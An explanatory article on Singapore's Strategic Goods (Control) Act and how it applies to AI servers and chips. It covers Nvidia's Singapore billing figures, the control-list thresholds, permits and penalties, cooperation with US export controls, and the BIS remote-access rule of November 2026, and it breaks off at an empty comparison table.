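# Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act and the enforcement of AI-chip transshipment

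## Singapore's place in the trade in AI chips

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 (SGCA) is Singapore's main law on trade in weapons and in civilian goods that could be used for weapons. It took effect on 1 January 2003. Under the Act, a company generally needs a permit to export listed goods from Singapore or move them through its ports, and must register before it arranges certain deals between foreign countries. The Act drew new attention in early 2025, when American politicians asked whether restricted AI chips were reaching China through Singapore, and Singapore's police began investigating local companies that had bought AI servers. The charges that followed are for fraud and related offences, not for breaches of the Act, and they remain allegations until a court decides them.

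### AI servers and the US controls

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. Few users buy them separately. Dell, Super Micro and other makers combine several with ordinary processors, memory and fast network links in one machine, sold as an AI server. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to October 2024, distinguishes direct customers, including server makers and distributors, from the cloud providers, businesses and public bodies that buy through them. A chip can therefore be sold several times before it reaches its end user, and a supplier early in that chain relies heavily on what later buyers declare.

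The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly for military reasons, since the computing power that trains a chatbot can also help design weapons, sift intelligence or run mass surveillance. The limits depended largely on a chip's performance, and Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just below them. The US blocked one of these, the H800, in 2023. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of another, the H20, to China also needed a licence, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for the resulting unsold stock and purchase commitments. In January 2026 the chairman of the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was pressing for strict enforcement of a new rule on the more powerful H200, under which exports require certification that the chips will not serve military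 purposes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a seller needs a licence from BIS depends on the item, the destination, the user and the intended use. If a server with Nvidia chips goes to a buyer in Singapore and then on to Malaysia, the EAR can still apply to the second shipment, which US law calls a re-export, even when no American company takes part in it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of parties who may receive items subject to the EAR only under a licence, even when another buyer of the same items might not need one.

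### Billing, delivery and use

Singapore has a large semiconductor industry, and its output grew by a third between 2020 and 2024, according to Gan (2026) in *Written reply to PQ on value of locally produced high-end AI chips*. But its factories concentrate on older designs for appliances, cars and industrial equipment, as Tan (2025), then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*. Singapore matters to the trade in advanced AI chips mostly as an office address and a port, so the sales figures are easy to misread.

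Singapore can appear in a chip seller's accounts even if the chips never enter the country. For example, an American cloud company might buy through a Singapore subsidiary, which receives the invoice, while the chips go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and the finished servers run in Texas. If a Singapore company takes delivery of a server there and then sends it to Malaysia, the delivery record does not show where it ends up. A server that stays in a Singapore data centre may be used remotely by a customer abroad.

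In the three months to 27 October 2024, Nvidia attributed $7.7 billion of its $35.1 billion revenue to Singapore, more than to China and second only to the United States. This 22% share caused controversy. Nvidia had classified the revenue by customers' billing location, and it explained in the same note that most of the shipments had gone elsewhere and that those to Singapore "were insignificant".

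Singapore's ministers later said that goods physically shipped into Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue in the same quarter (Tan and Balakrishnan, 2025, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*). Heijmans (2025), who covered the sitting for Bloomberg, gives the same three-month period, so both percentages are shares of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from August to October 2024. Goods delivered to Singapore were therefore worth less than $351 million, compared with $7.7 billion billed there, or under five cents for each dollar invoiced.

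People have since quoted the two figures less precisely. In the same sitting, Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, spoke of 1% having come to Singapore and gone into data centres there, which conflates delivery with use. In November 2026, after the US had announced a new licence rule covering Singapore, the Straits Times article *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) described the 1% as chips "actually used in the country" and dated the statistics to 2025. The ministers spoke in 2025, but their figures were for sales in 2024 and measured the value of deliveries. Jamus Lim, the opposition member who questioned them, mistakenly compared a quarterly figure for Singapore, about $7 billion, with Nvidia's nine-month total of $91 billion. Singapore's nine-month figure was $17.4 billion, or 19%, so his conclusion of "around 20%" still holds.

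Figures for other periods are broadly similar. *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*, a Fortune report by Lionel Lim (2025), puts Nvidia's Singapore revenue at $23.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, ten times the level of two years before. Nvidia put shipments to customers in Singapore at about 2% of its revenue for that year, which is higher than the ministers' figure for the single quarter. Deliveries presumably varied over the year, though the company and the ministers may also have counted differently.

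The usual explanation for the gap is centralised invoicing. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that Singapore again accounted for 22% of billed revenue in May to July 2025, and that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there came from orders for US-based customers. This is the best evidence for that explanation, but it comes from the seller and covers a later period than the one that first raised concern. It also identifies the customers' home country, which may not be where the chips are. The remaining share, under 1%, could have been worth up to about $100 million in the quarter.

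Nvidia then stopped publishing the Singapore figure. It now sorts revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and the fiscal 2026 version of *Segment Information* has no separate line for Singapore. Nvidia also restated earlier years, which allows a rough test of the invoicing explanation. For the year to January 2025, its annual report had put the foreign share of revenue at 53% by billing location, leaving 47% for the United States. By headquarters, American customers supplied $77.5 billion of the $130.5 billion total, or 59%. The higher share is consistent with American companies receiving many of their invoices abroad.

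China's total also seems higher when sales are counted by customers' headquarters instead of billing location. By headquarters it was $25.0 billion for the full year, while by billing location it was only $11.6 billion for the first nine months, and one more quarter can hardly account for the difference. This suggests that some Chinese companies were also buying through addresses outside China. Such purchases can be lawful, and these totals do not show which addresses the companies used or which products they bought.

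None of these percentages measures use, for which the only source is the ministers' description. Tan said the chips delivered to Singapore mainly served major enterprises and the government, and Balakrishnan added the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. It is also unclear whether Tan's figure, which he described as covering products "sold by Nvidia", includes servers that a server maker assembles in another country from chips it has bought and then ships to a customer in Singapore. This matters because the police investigations concern purchases of servers.

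### Why Singapore passed the Act

Singapore wrote the Act for goods very different from AI chips. Iswaran, then minister of state for trade and industry, recalled in *2nd Reading by MOS Iswaran on Strategic Goods (Control) (Amendment) Bill* (2007) that the government had announced an export control system in 2002, in response to international efforts against terrorism and trafficking in weapons of mass destruction. The Act's long title, reproduced in Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002), refers to strategic goods and to anything capable of helping to make or acquire such weapons and the missiles that deliver them. Ministers also worried that an overly strict system might send legitimate cargo to other ports, so they began with a fairly short control list.

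By 2007 the Singapore government thought its list of controlled goods was too short. The United Nations Security Council had recently imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and Iswaran argued that a responsible transshipment hub should tighten its rules. Four groups of supplier countries maintain the main international control lists: the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Singapore's list covered about a third of their items, and the government planned to adopt all of them. The Wassenaar list matters most for electronics because it includes computers and chips above certain technical limits.

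According to its explanatory statement, the Parliament of Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) (Amendment) Bill* (2007) had three purposes: to extend the Act to dual-use goods and technology that the minister prescribes, to regulate listed goods in transit, and to move the list out of the Act into a ministerial order. A new section 4A let the minister set the list by order, so the government can now update it without returning to Parliament. Before 2007, only some listed goods, such as military and nuclear items, needed a permit for transshipment, and cargo that stayed aboard the same ship or aircraft needed one only if it was intended for weapons of mass destruction. The bill applied the whole list to both transshipped cargo and cargo that stayed aboard.

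The government softened this for ordinary cargo. Iswaran told Parliament that newly listed goods passing through a free trade zone would need a permit only if they stayed more than 21 days when travelling by air, or 45 days by sea. The concession excluded military goods, nuclear, chemical and biological items already under transshipment control, and anything with a known or suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. Companies with good internal controls could also get one approval for many shipments of the same product. The speech is almost entirely about terrorists, proliferation and the burden on traders, and does not mention a rivalry between two large economies over commercial computing power.

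### Who enforces the law

Singapore Customs administers the Act day to day. According to its *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, the agency handles permit applications, registers and audits arms brokers, and enforces the Act. Its officers review documents, audit past shipments and inspect suspicious cargo, including cargo inside the free trade zones. They work with the Immigration & Checkpoints Authority, which guards the borders, and with the Singapore Police Force.

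The police's Commercial Affairs Department investigates fraud, money laundering and other financial crime, whether or not the goods involved need a permit. The police may therefore look into a suspicious server deal as a possible deception while customs officers examine the shipment. The Attorney-General, who is also the Public Prosecutor, decides whether to bring charges and for which offences, and lawyers from the Attorney-General's Chambers conduct the major cases.

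### The DeepSeek question

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that seemed to match the work of leading American developers. US technology shares lost around $1 trillion in value, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, said they had A100 and H800 chips from before the US cut off sales of each. American officials were reportedly looking into whether DeepSeek had also bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. Nvidia said DeepSeek's chips complied fully with the export rules, according to CNBC's *Singapore says U.S. firms should comply with export controls* (2025).

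On 29 January the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz. Most of their letter was about controlling the H20 and keeping Chinese AI systems out of American government. Near the end, they cited Singapore as an example of a third country with a high risk of diversion. They wrote that such countries "should be subject to strict licensing requirements" unless they were willing to crack down on Chinese transshipment.

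Their evidence was the 22% figure. They acknowledged that most of the shipments had gone to users outside Singapore, but took this as a sign that goods were passing through. The Nvidia filing they cited suggests otherwise, since a chip that never enters Singapore cannot be sent on from there to China. The letter contains no example of a diverted shipment. However, the low delivery figure does not rule out diversion, because a company with a Singapore address can mislead a supplier about the real user wherever the goods are shipped.

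On 1 February, the Ministry of Trade and Industry issued its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025). The ministry repeated Nvidia's explanation that many customers use Singapore entities to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other Western countries, and Nvidia's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. It also said it expected American companies to comply with US export controls and Singapore law, and promised that Singapore's enforcement agencies would keep cooperating with their US counterparts. Before the end of the month, police and customs officers had searched more than 20 locations and arrested nine people, three of whom were soon charged with fraud or conspiracy to commit fraud.

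## What the Act controls and what it punishes

A company can breach the SGCA without lying to anyone, because its liability depends on whether the goods are on Singapore's control list, how they travel and, in some cases, what the buyer plans to do with them.

### The control list

Section 4A of the Act, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, lets the minister list any military or dual-use goods. Dual-use goods are those that can serve a non-military purpose and also either a military purpose or work on weapons of mass destruction. That definition is broad enough to cover an ordinary truck, but goods become strategic goods only when the minister lists them.

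The list is in Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025. A newer version may have replaced it, since Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control List Overview* refers to a 2026 Order in its text but to the 2025 Order in a caption. The 2025 Order has 149 category codes, according to Feroz's industry presentation *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (2025). Military codes begin with ML. In dual-use codes, the first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item, such as A for equipment or E for technology. Singapore based its dual-use list on the European Union's 2024 list, which combines the controls of the four supplier groups. The American EAR use the same numbering for many entries.

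### Whether an AI server is a strategic good

The entry most likely to cover an AI server is 4A003.b, for digital computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. The measure comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement and counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. For a computer with *n* processors that share memory, it is

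APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

where R is a processor's peak 64-bit speed in teraflops and W is a weight: 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other.

Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions often need 64-bit precision. AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip can be excellent for AI and still score poorly.

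The US entries more closely match the hardware AI developers need. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Under the thresholds BIS set in October 2023, a chip's main score is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and a score of 4,800 or more puts the chip in 3A090. Some chips with lower scores also qualify if their performance is high enough relative to their area of silicon.

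Nvidia's published speeds allow a rough comparison of servers with eight identical chips. The B300 is newer than the H100, and Nvidia gave up most of the B300's 64-bit speed in favour of low-precision AI work.

| Chip in an eight-chip server | 64-bit teraflops per chip | Singapore score for the server, at weights of 0.3 and 0.9 (limit 70) | US score per chip (main limit 4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
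| H100 | 34 | 82 and 245 | about 15,800 |
| H20 | 1 | 2.4 and 7.2 | about 2,400 |
| B300 | about 1.25 | 3 and 9 | above 30,000 |

For eight H100s at the lower weight, the sum is 8 × 34 × 0.3 = 81.6, so a server with eight of them is probably a strategic good in Singapore. Servers with eight H20s or eight B300s are not, at least under this entry, although the B300 server is much better at AI work than the H100 server and scores far above the US limit.

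The H100 result assumes that all eight chips share memory, which is probably true given the fast links between them. It also uses the speed of the H100's general arithmetic units, and counting its specialised matrix units would roughly double the score. With only four chips, the server would score 41 or 122 depending on the weight, so the choice of weight would determine whether it is controlled. Singapore Customs' *What Are “Strategic Goods”?* (2026) gives only the general guidance that control depends on "specifications and capability, not appearance alone". The minister could settle the question for a particular model by formally declaring, under section 35 of the Act, that specified goods are or are not strategic goods.

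The limit of 70 was not a response to the recent trade in AI chips through Singapore. Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department publishes the same limit for its own entry 4A003. Feroz lists the codes that Singapore amended in 2025, and none is in the computer category, which suggests that the limit was already 70 under the 2024 Order.

Another computer entry, 4A004, covers "neural computers" and "systolic array computers", which sound like AI hardware, but the Singapore Statutes Online text defines both too narrowly to include GPUs. A neural computer must have hardware that can change the weights and number of connections between its components, whereas a GPU keeps a neural network's weights in memory as ordinary data. A systolic array computer must let the user control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates, which GPUs do not allow.

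Parts can also need a permit. Entry 4A003.c covers assemblies designed to combine processors so that together they exceed the limit of 70, so it could apply to a board of eight H100s shipped without the rest of the server. For a single chip, the main entry is 3A001, on integrated circuits. The Wassenaar version concentrates on features such as radiation resistance and has no equivalent of the US score for AI chips, but Singapore amended its 3A001 in 2025, and a dealer would have to check the current wording. The list sets a far lower threshold for design technology than for finished computers. Entry 3E002 covers technology for designing certain processor cores that complete more than four 64-bit calculations per cycle.

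Malaysia has dealt with AI chips more directly. A directive from its trade ministry, MITI (2025), has a separate code, 3U090, with performance limits for chips, and another, 4U090, for computers containing chips that reach those limits. The directive also has a sub-entry for goods already in 4A003, which suggests that some AI computers fall within that older entry. Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* reports that the EU's 2025 update added integrated circuits under a new code, 3A501. The EU extended that list of circuits in November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Singapore's 2025 Order follows the EU list from before both changes.

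### Export, transshipment and transit

Section 5 of the Act prohibits anyone from exporting strategic goods, transshipping them or bringing them in transit without a permit. Exporting means taking goods out of Singapore by land, water or air. It includes loading them onto a ship, aircraft or lorry for that purpose, so an exporter can commit the offence before the goods leave.

Transshipment means unloading goods from the conveyance that brought them to Singapore and loading them onto the same or another conveyance to leave. The goods must travel on a through bill of lading, airway bill or manifest, which covers the whole journey between two foreign places and names no one in Singapore as consignee, the party due to receive the goods from the carrier. Goods in transit stay on the ship or aircraft. The Act does not cover foreign ships and aircraft that pass through Singapore's waters or airspace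 without stopping.

If the transport document names a Singapore company as consignee, the onward shipment is an export, even if the goods stay at the airport for only a few hours. Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control* calls this a re-export, as US law does.

Section 5 also covers electronic transfers of listed technology, including making it available on a computer in Singapore to someone abroad. "Technology" here means information or software needed to develop, produce or use goods. A controlled chip design sent by email would qualify, but computing time on a server is not obviously technology in this sense.

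Every export of listed goods needs a permit. The rules for transshipment and transit are looser, as Feroz explains. Transshipment needs a permit if the goods are also on a shorter list in the Fourth Schedule to the Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations, and transit needs one if they are in the Fifth Schedule. Other listed goods still come under the 2007 concession, which has free trade zone limits of 21 days by air and 45 by sea.

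Singapore added 37 category codes to each schedule in May 2019, according to Singapore Customs' *Singapore’s Strategic Trade Control Regime Updates* (2020). If the Fourth Schedule includes code 4A003, an H100 server needs a permit however briefly it stops in Singapore. If not, the server could spend three weeks in an airport free trade zone without one.

### Permits

Section 7 of the Act lets the Director-General of Customs grant permits, attach conditions to them and later cancel them. A dissatisfied applicant can appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. Traders must apply at least five working days before loading or, for transit, before the conveyance arrives. Permit holders must keep the records the regulations require. Breaking a prescribed condition without a lawful excuse carries a fine of up to S$50,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

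A foreign licence or exemption does not replace a Singapore permit, and Singapore Customs lists relying on one instead of a permit among common offences. This mistake could become more common. The US rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents that meet reporting requirements, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). An exempt company would still need a Singapore permit to export a listed server from Singapore.

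### The catch-all control

Goods that are not on the list can still need a permit under section 5(2), often called the catch-all control. It applies if an authorised officer has notified the trader that the goods are intended or likely to be used for a "relevant activity", if the trader knows they are intended for such use, or if the trader has reasonable grounds to suspect such use.

A relevant activity is work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, from development to storage, or on missiles capable of delivering them. The catch-all applies even if the goods will be used only partly for such work, so a seller who knows that a laboratory will spend a tenth of an H20 server's time simulating nuclear warheads needs a permit to export the server. It does not apply if the server will be used only to design conventional artillery, run mass surveillance or train a large chatbot, even if the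 customer is an army. The minister's power to list goods, by contrast, extends to goods with any military use.

The Act's catch-all applies only if a trader has been notified, knows or reasonably suspects that goods would be used for weapons of mass destruction. The summary by Singapore Customs makes it sound wider by describing any goods that "may be used" for such weapons as automatically controlled, which could cover almost any computer. A trader accused on the ground of suspicion has a defence if it made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied that the goods would not be used for that purpose.

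### Brokering

Section 6 applies to people who arrange or negotiate deals, or help others to do so, when they know or have reason to believe that the goods will move from one foreign country to another. The goods need not pass through Singapore. At first sight, this covers a Singapore company that buys servers in Taiwan and has them delivered to Malaysia.

But the brokering list is very short. Legal Wires' *Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order 2019* lists goods in categories ML1 to ML4 and ML8 (guns, larger weapons, ammunition, bombs and missiles, and explosives and similar materials) and some related technology. The list includes no computers, not even those that exceed the limit in 4A003.

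Brokers of listed arms must register with Customs. Brokering any other goods requires a permit on the same three grounds as in section 5(2): a notified, known or suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. Section 6, which covers brokering, exempts companies that provide only transport, finance, insurance or general advertising for a deal.

### One consignment by four routes

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells S$10 million of eight-chip H100 servers that will end up in Malaysia, and that the servers exceed the limit in 4A003.b.

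| Route | Status under the Act | Strategic goods permit |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore firm takes delivery and sends the servers on to Malaysia | Export | Required |
| The servers change aircraft in Singapore on a through airway bill to a Malaysian consignee | Transshipment | Required if 4A003 is on the Fourth Schedule or the servers stay in the free trade zone for more than 21 days |
| The servers stay aboard a ship that calls at Singapore | Transit | Required if 4A003 is on the Fifth Schedule or the stay in the free trade zone exceeds 45 days |
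| The servers fly directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, and a Singapore firm receives the invoice | No controlled movement, and not listed for brokering | Not required |

The first two routes could involve the same crates on the same two flights, differing only in the consignee named on the transport document. In the fourth, the Singapore firm needs no permit even if it chose the supplier, negotiated the price and paid for everything.

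If the servers contained B300s and fell under no other entry, none of the routes would require a permit. If there were a known link to weapons of mass destruction, then whatever the chip, the first three routes would require a permit for the movement, and the Singapore firm in the fourth would need one to arrange the deal.

### Penalties

For a first offence under section 5 or 6, the maximum fine is S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. The court can impose up to two years in prison, with or without a fine. For a repeat offence, the maximum fine rises to S$200,000 or four times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and the maximum prison term rises to three years.

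If the Singapore firm on the first route had no permit, it could face a fine of up to S$30 million, or S$40 million for a repeat offence. These maximums are based on the value of the goods at the time of the offence. The fixed maximums apply only to goods worth less than about S$33,000, or S$50,000 for repeat offenders, and a large AI server costs far more than either amount. The prison terms are short compared with the maximum of 20 years for fraud by false representation.

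Many cases need never reach court because section 31 lets a senior officer compound certain offences, which means accepting a payment instead of prosecuting. The regulations determine which offences qualify, and the payment cannot exceed S$10,000 per offence. Singapore Customs has accepted such a payment from a company that arranged the disposal of old ammunition abroad without registering as a broker. If an offence involving the S$10 million consignment were compounded, the payment would be at most S$10,000, compared with a maximum fine of S$30 million for a first offence.

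Section 30 punishes false or misleading information with a fine of up to S$50,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. It applies to statements made in connection with an application for a permit or registration, or in response to a requirement under the Act to give officers information. A false statement to Customs about a server's end user could therefore be an offence, but the same statement to Dell or Super Micro would not be, because they are private suppliers.

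A small trading company might be unable to pay a fine of S$30 million. Section 32 also makes a company's directors, managers and similar officers liable if they consented to the offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. Prosecutors therefore do not have to show that a director planned the shipment.

### Search, seizure and forfeiture

Officers normally need a magistrate's warrant to search premises, and the warrant is valid for a month. A senior officer can search without one if waiting would probably allow someone to remove the evidence. Officers can also board ships and aircraft, order them not to leave, inspect computers and arrest suspects without a warrant. They must bring an arrested person before a magistrate within 48 hours, not counting travel time.

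These powers extend to the free trade zones, which traders often treat as outside the customs territory. Section 13 expressly includes the zones and overrides the Free Trade Zones Act. When officers seize a large consignment, they can open and test a sample, and the court presumes that the other packages hold the same goods unless someone shows otherwise.

Officers still need to suspect an offence under the Act before they can use its search powers. If they find a room full of B300 servers that no control-list entry covers, and nothing links the servers to weapons of mass destruction, the Act gives them no ground to seize the machines. They would have to rely on another law, such as those on customs declarations or fraud.

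If there is an offence under section 5 or 6, a court can order the forfeiture of the goods and anything used to commit the offence, even if prosecutors have charged nobody. Anyone who claims an interest in the goods, such as a lender or an unpaid supplier, and asks to be heard must first have a chance to object.

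## How the Act relates to US export controls

Singapore Customs cannot seize a server just because its sale violates US export controls. The two countries still need each other's help, since American companies supply the chips and many buyers keep their records in Singapore.

### Singapore's policy on foreign controls

*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a Ministry of Home Affairs press release of 12 November, gives the clearest account of the policy. Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, but it expects companies in Singapore to take them into account in their international business. It does not condone companies that use a connection with Singapore to evade these controls "through fraud or dishonest practices", and it acts when it has evidence that someone has broken Singapore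 law.

If a Singapore company openly sends an unlisted server to a customer the US government distrusts, and tells its supplier the truth, it may have broken American law but has deceived nobody. If it lied to the supplier about the customer, the police could treat the same sale as fraud.

Ministers have not always included that qualification. On 17 November two other ministries said that Singapore did not condone the circumvention of foreign laws and did not mention fraud, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, went further and promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that used Singapore to get around foreign controls, Tham reports. But a prosecutor still needs an offence under Singapore law, and the two ministries threatened action only against those who break Singapore's own laws.

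United Nations sanctions differ from US export controls because Security Council decisions bind every member state. Singapore Customs applies UN trade sanctions mainly through the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act 1995, not the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, has separate regulations on matters such as freezing North Korean assets. The Security Council has not restricted chip sales to China, which could veto any such measure, so Singapore treats the US chip controls as unilateral.

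### One shipment under two laws

The Act applies to goods of any origin that move through Singapore, whereas the EAR apply to American technology anywhere in the world. A Singapore company sending an eight-chip B300 server to a Malaysian customer probably needs no permit under the Act, because the server falls below the limit in Singapore's control-list entry for computers. Since 19 November 2026, however, the company has needed a BIS licence for the same shipment unless the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

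Shipping AI chips without a required US licence is not in itself an offence under the Act, so Singapore Customs cannot investigate it as one. The US government could prosecute the company responsible or put it on the Entity List, but it would need Singapore's cooperation to arrest a director or search an office in Singapore.

American policy can also change direction quickly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules for Singapore. A country that enforced American controls as its own would have had to follow both changes.

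### Shared lists, inspections and information

The US and Singaporean control lists overlap because both draw on the lists of the four supplier groups, but Singapore has not adopted the US entries for AI chips.

American officials also inspect goods in Singapore. In a post-shipment verification, BIS visits a buyer to check whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as declared. BIS has no power to search premises in Singapore, so these visits depend on consent. The Ministry of Home Affairs described one at the cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025 as voluntary. A visit can show that servers are in the right room on a particular day, but it is much less useful if the buyer has already sent them to another country.

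Section 12 of the Act deals with information that traders give to Customs, either as permit holders or in answer to an officer's written notice. Officials must normally keep it confidential unless the person in charge of the matter consents in writing. An official who breaks this rule faces a fine of up to S$6,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. Officials may use the information for investigations and prosecutions under any Singapore law. They may also pass it to a foreign authority that is investigating or prosecuting an offence committed abroad, on conditions that Singapore Statutes Online sets out:

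- The offence must involve strategic goods or technology, or anything that may be used to make or acquire weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them.
- Disclosure must be unlikely to harm Singapore's sovereignty, security or other essential interests.
- The foreign authority must use the information only for the case for which it asked, and must promise to obey any limits the minister sets.
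- Any further conditions that the minister has prescribed must also be met.

The weapons condition in section 12 requires only that the goods *may* be used for such weapons, so it is broader than the catch-all control in section 5, which depends on what someone intends or is likely to do with the goods. A B300 server could help simulate a warhead, so Customs could arguably share a trader's records about it even though the trader needed no export permit. But Customs may have few records of a sale that required no application.

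It may be harder to show that the offence took place abroad. If a Singapore company lies to a supplier in California, at least part of the offence arguably happens in the United States. But if the company only sends a server from Singapore to Malaysia without an American licence, its lawyers could argue that no part of the offence happened there. The limit on use in section 12, as worded, would also prevent BIS from using records obtained for a criminal case to refuse a licence or justify an Entity List entry.

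Section 12 permits disclosure but does not require it, and it does not govern everything the police collect in a fraud investigation.

### The controls on Russia in 2022

Singapore has restricted exports to Russia without a UN mandate. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion. On 5 March, Singapore's foreign ministry announced a ban on transfers to Russia of all items on the military list and of dual-use items in three categories: electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. Singapore also restricted dealings with several Russian banks. The government argued that a small state has a vital interest in opposing the invasion of one country by another.

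The ban did not require Parliament to amend the Act, because goods on the control list already needed a permit, which Customs could refuse. The ban covered only goods on the list, and the list's computer category does not include ordinary laptops.

Singapore acted alongside the United States and others, but it chose the goods from its own list and enforced the measures under its own law. Under the policy on unilateral controls, Singapore can therefore adopt a restriction similar to an American one, but it decides for itself when to do so.

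### Earlier cases

The best-known dispute over American electronics concerned Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean also known as Steven Lim. According to US prosecutors, Lim and others bought 6,000 radio modules from a Minnesota company in 2007 and 2008, told the company that Singapore was the final destination, and sent the modules on to Iran. The modules had ordinary office uses, such as linking computers to printers. Coalition forces later found at least 16 of them in unexploded roadside bombs in Iraq.

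The United States charged Lim under its own law and asked Singapore to extradite him. Singapore police arrested him in October 2011, but the High Court blocked the extradition in 2012, finding that the alleged conduct was not an extraditable offence under Singapore law. Indonesia arrested Lim in 2014 and handed him over to the United States in 2016. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States, and a US court sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2017.

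Singapore Customs' *Enforcement* describes a Singaporean man who tried to buy weapons and ammunition for a foreign terrorist organisation. The United States prosecuted him for conspiring to provide material support, and a Singapore court allowed his extradition. He received 57 months in prison. Customs notes that his conduct was also an offence under section 6 of the Act, which covers brokering. The paragraph it cites now concerns weapons of mass destruction, perhaps because Parliament amended the section in 2007.

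The two cases suggest that the Act can matter to an American prosecution even when nobody is charged under it. Extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Arms brokering was a crime in both, but the High Court found that the conduct involving the radio modules was not.

In one of Singapore's own cases, a freight forwarder exported military electronic connectors without a permit and declared them as ordinary connectors. Singapore prosecuted the company under section 5(1)(a), which covers the export of listed goods, and a court fined it. Singapore Customs does not give the size of the fine. It also does not give the origin of the connectors, so it is unclear whether the case involved American goods. The case shows that Singapore does not need to prove where controlled electronics ended up to prosecute a company for exporting them.

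In another Singapore case, two people received prison terms of 9 and 18 months for brokering arms to Syria, presumably under section 6. None of the cases that Singapore Customs highlights involves AI chips or servers, but these are only a selection, and Customs does not say how many prosecutions it has brought.

### The American licence rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from BIS, requires a licence for advanced chips, and computers that contain them, going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It announced the rule on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

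The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within each of the five destinations. A Singapore company therefore needs a US licence even to sell a server to another company in Singapore. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Amazon's data centres in Singapore can qualify, but sales of the same servers to a local competitor need a licence. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier market.

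BIS also restricted chip sales to data centres anywhere in the world. A Chinese company may not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them over the internet. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

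The threshold is 12 million points on the US performance score, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. With the B300, the threshold is fewer than 400 chips. Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres, so they cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

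The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Garekar mistakenly reports that the whole rule takes effect after 90 days. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

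The legal position before the rule is disputed. Garekar writes that data centres in the region could legally supply computing power to Chinese technology companies until November 2026. Morrison Foerster considers several of the claims BIS made in the rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements to be contestable.

The table compares the rule with the Act under three assumptions: there is no link to weapons of mass destruction, no other Singapore list entry covers the B300 server, and the H100 server exceeds Singapore's limit of 70.

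| Transaction | Permit under Singapore's Act | Licence under the new US rule |
|---|---|---|
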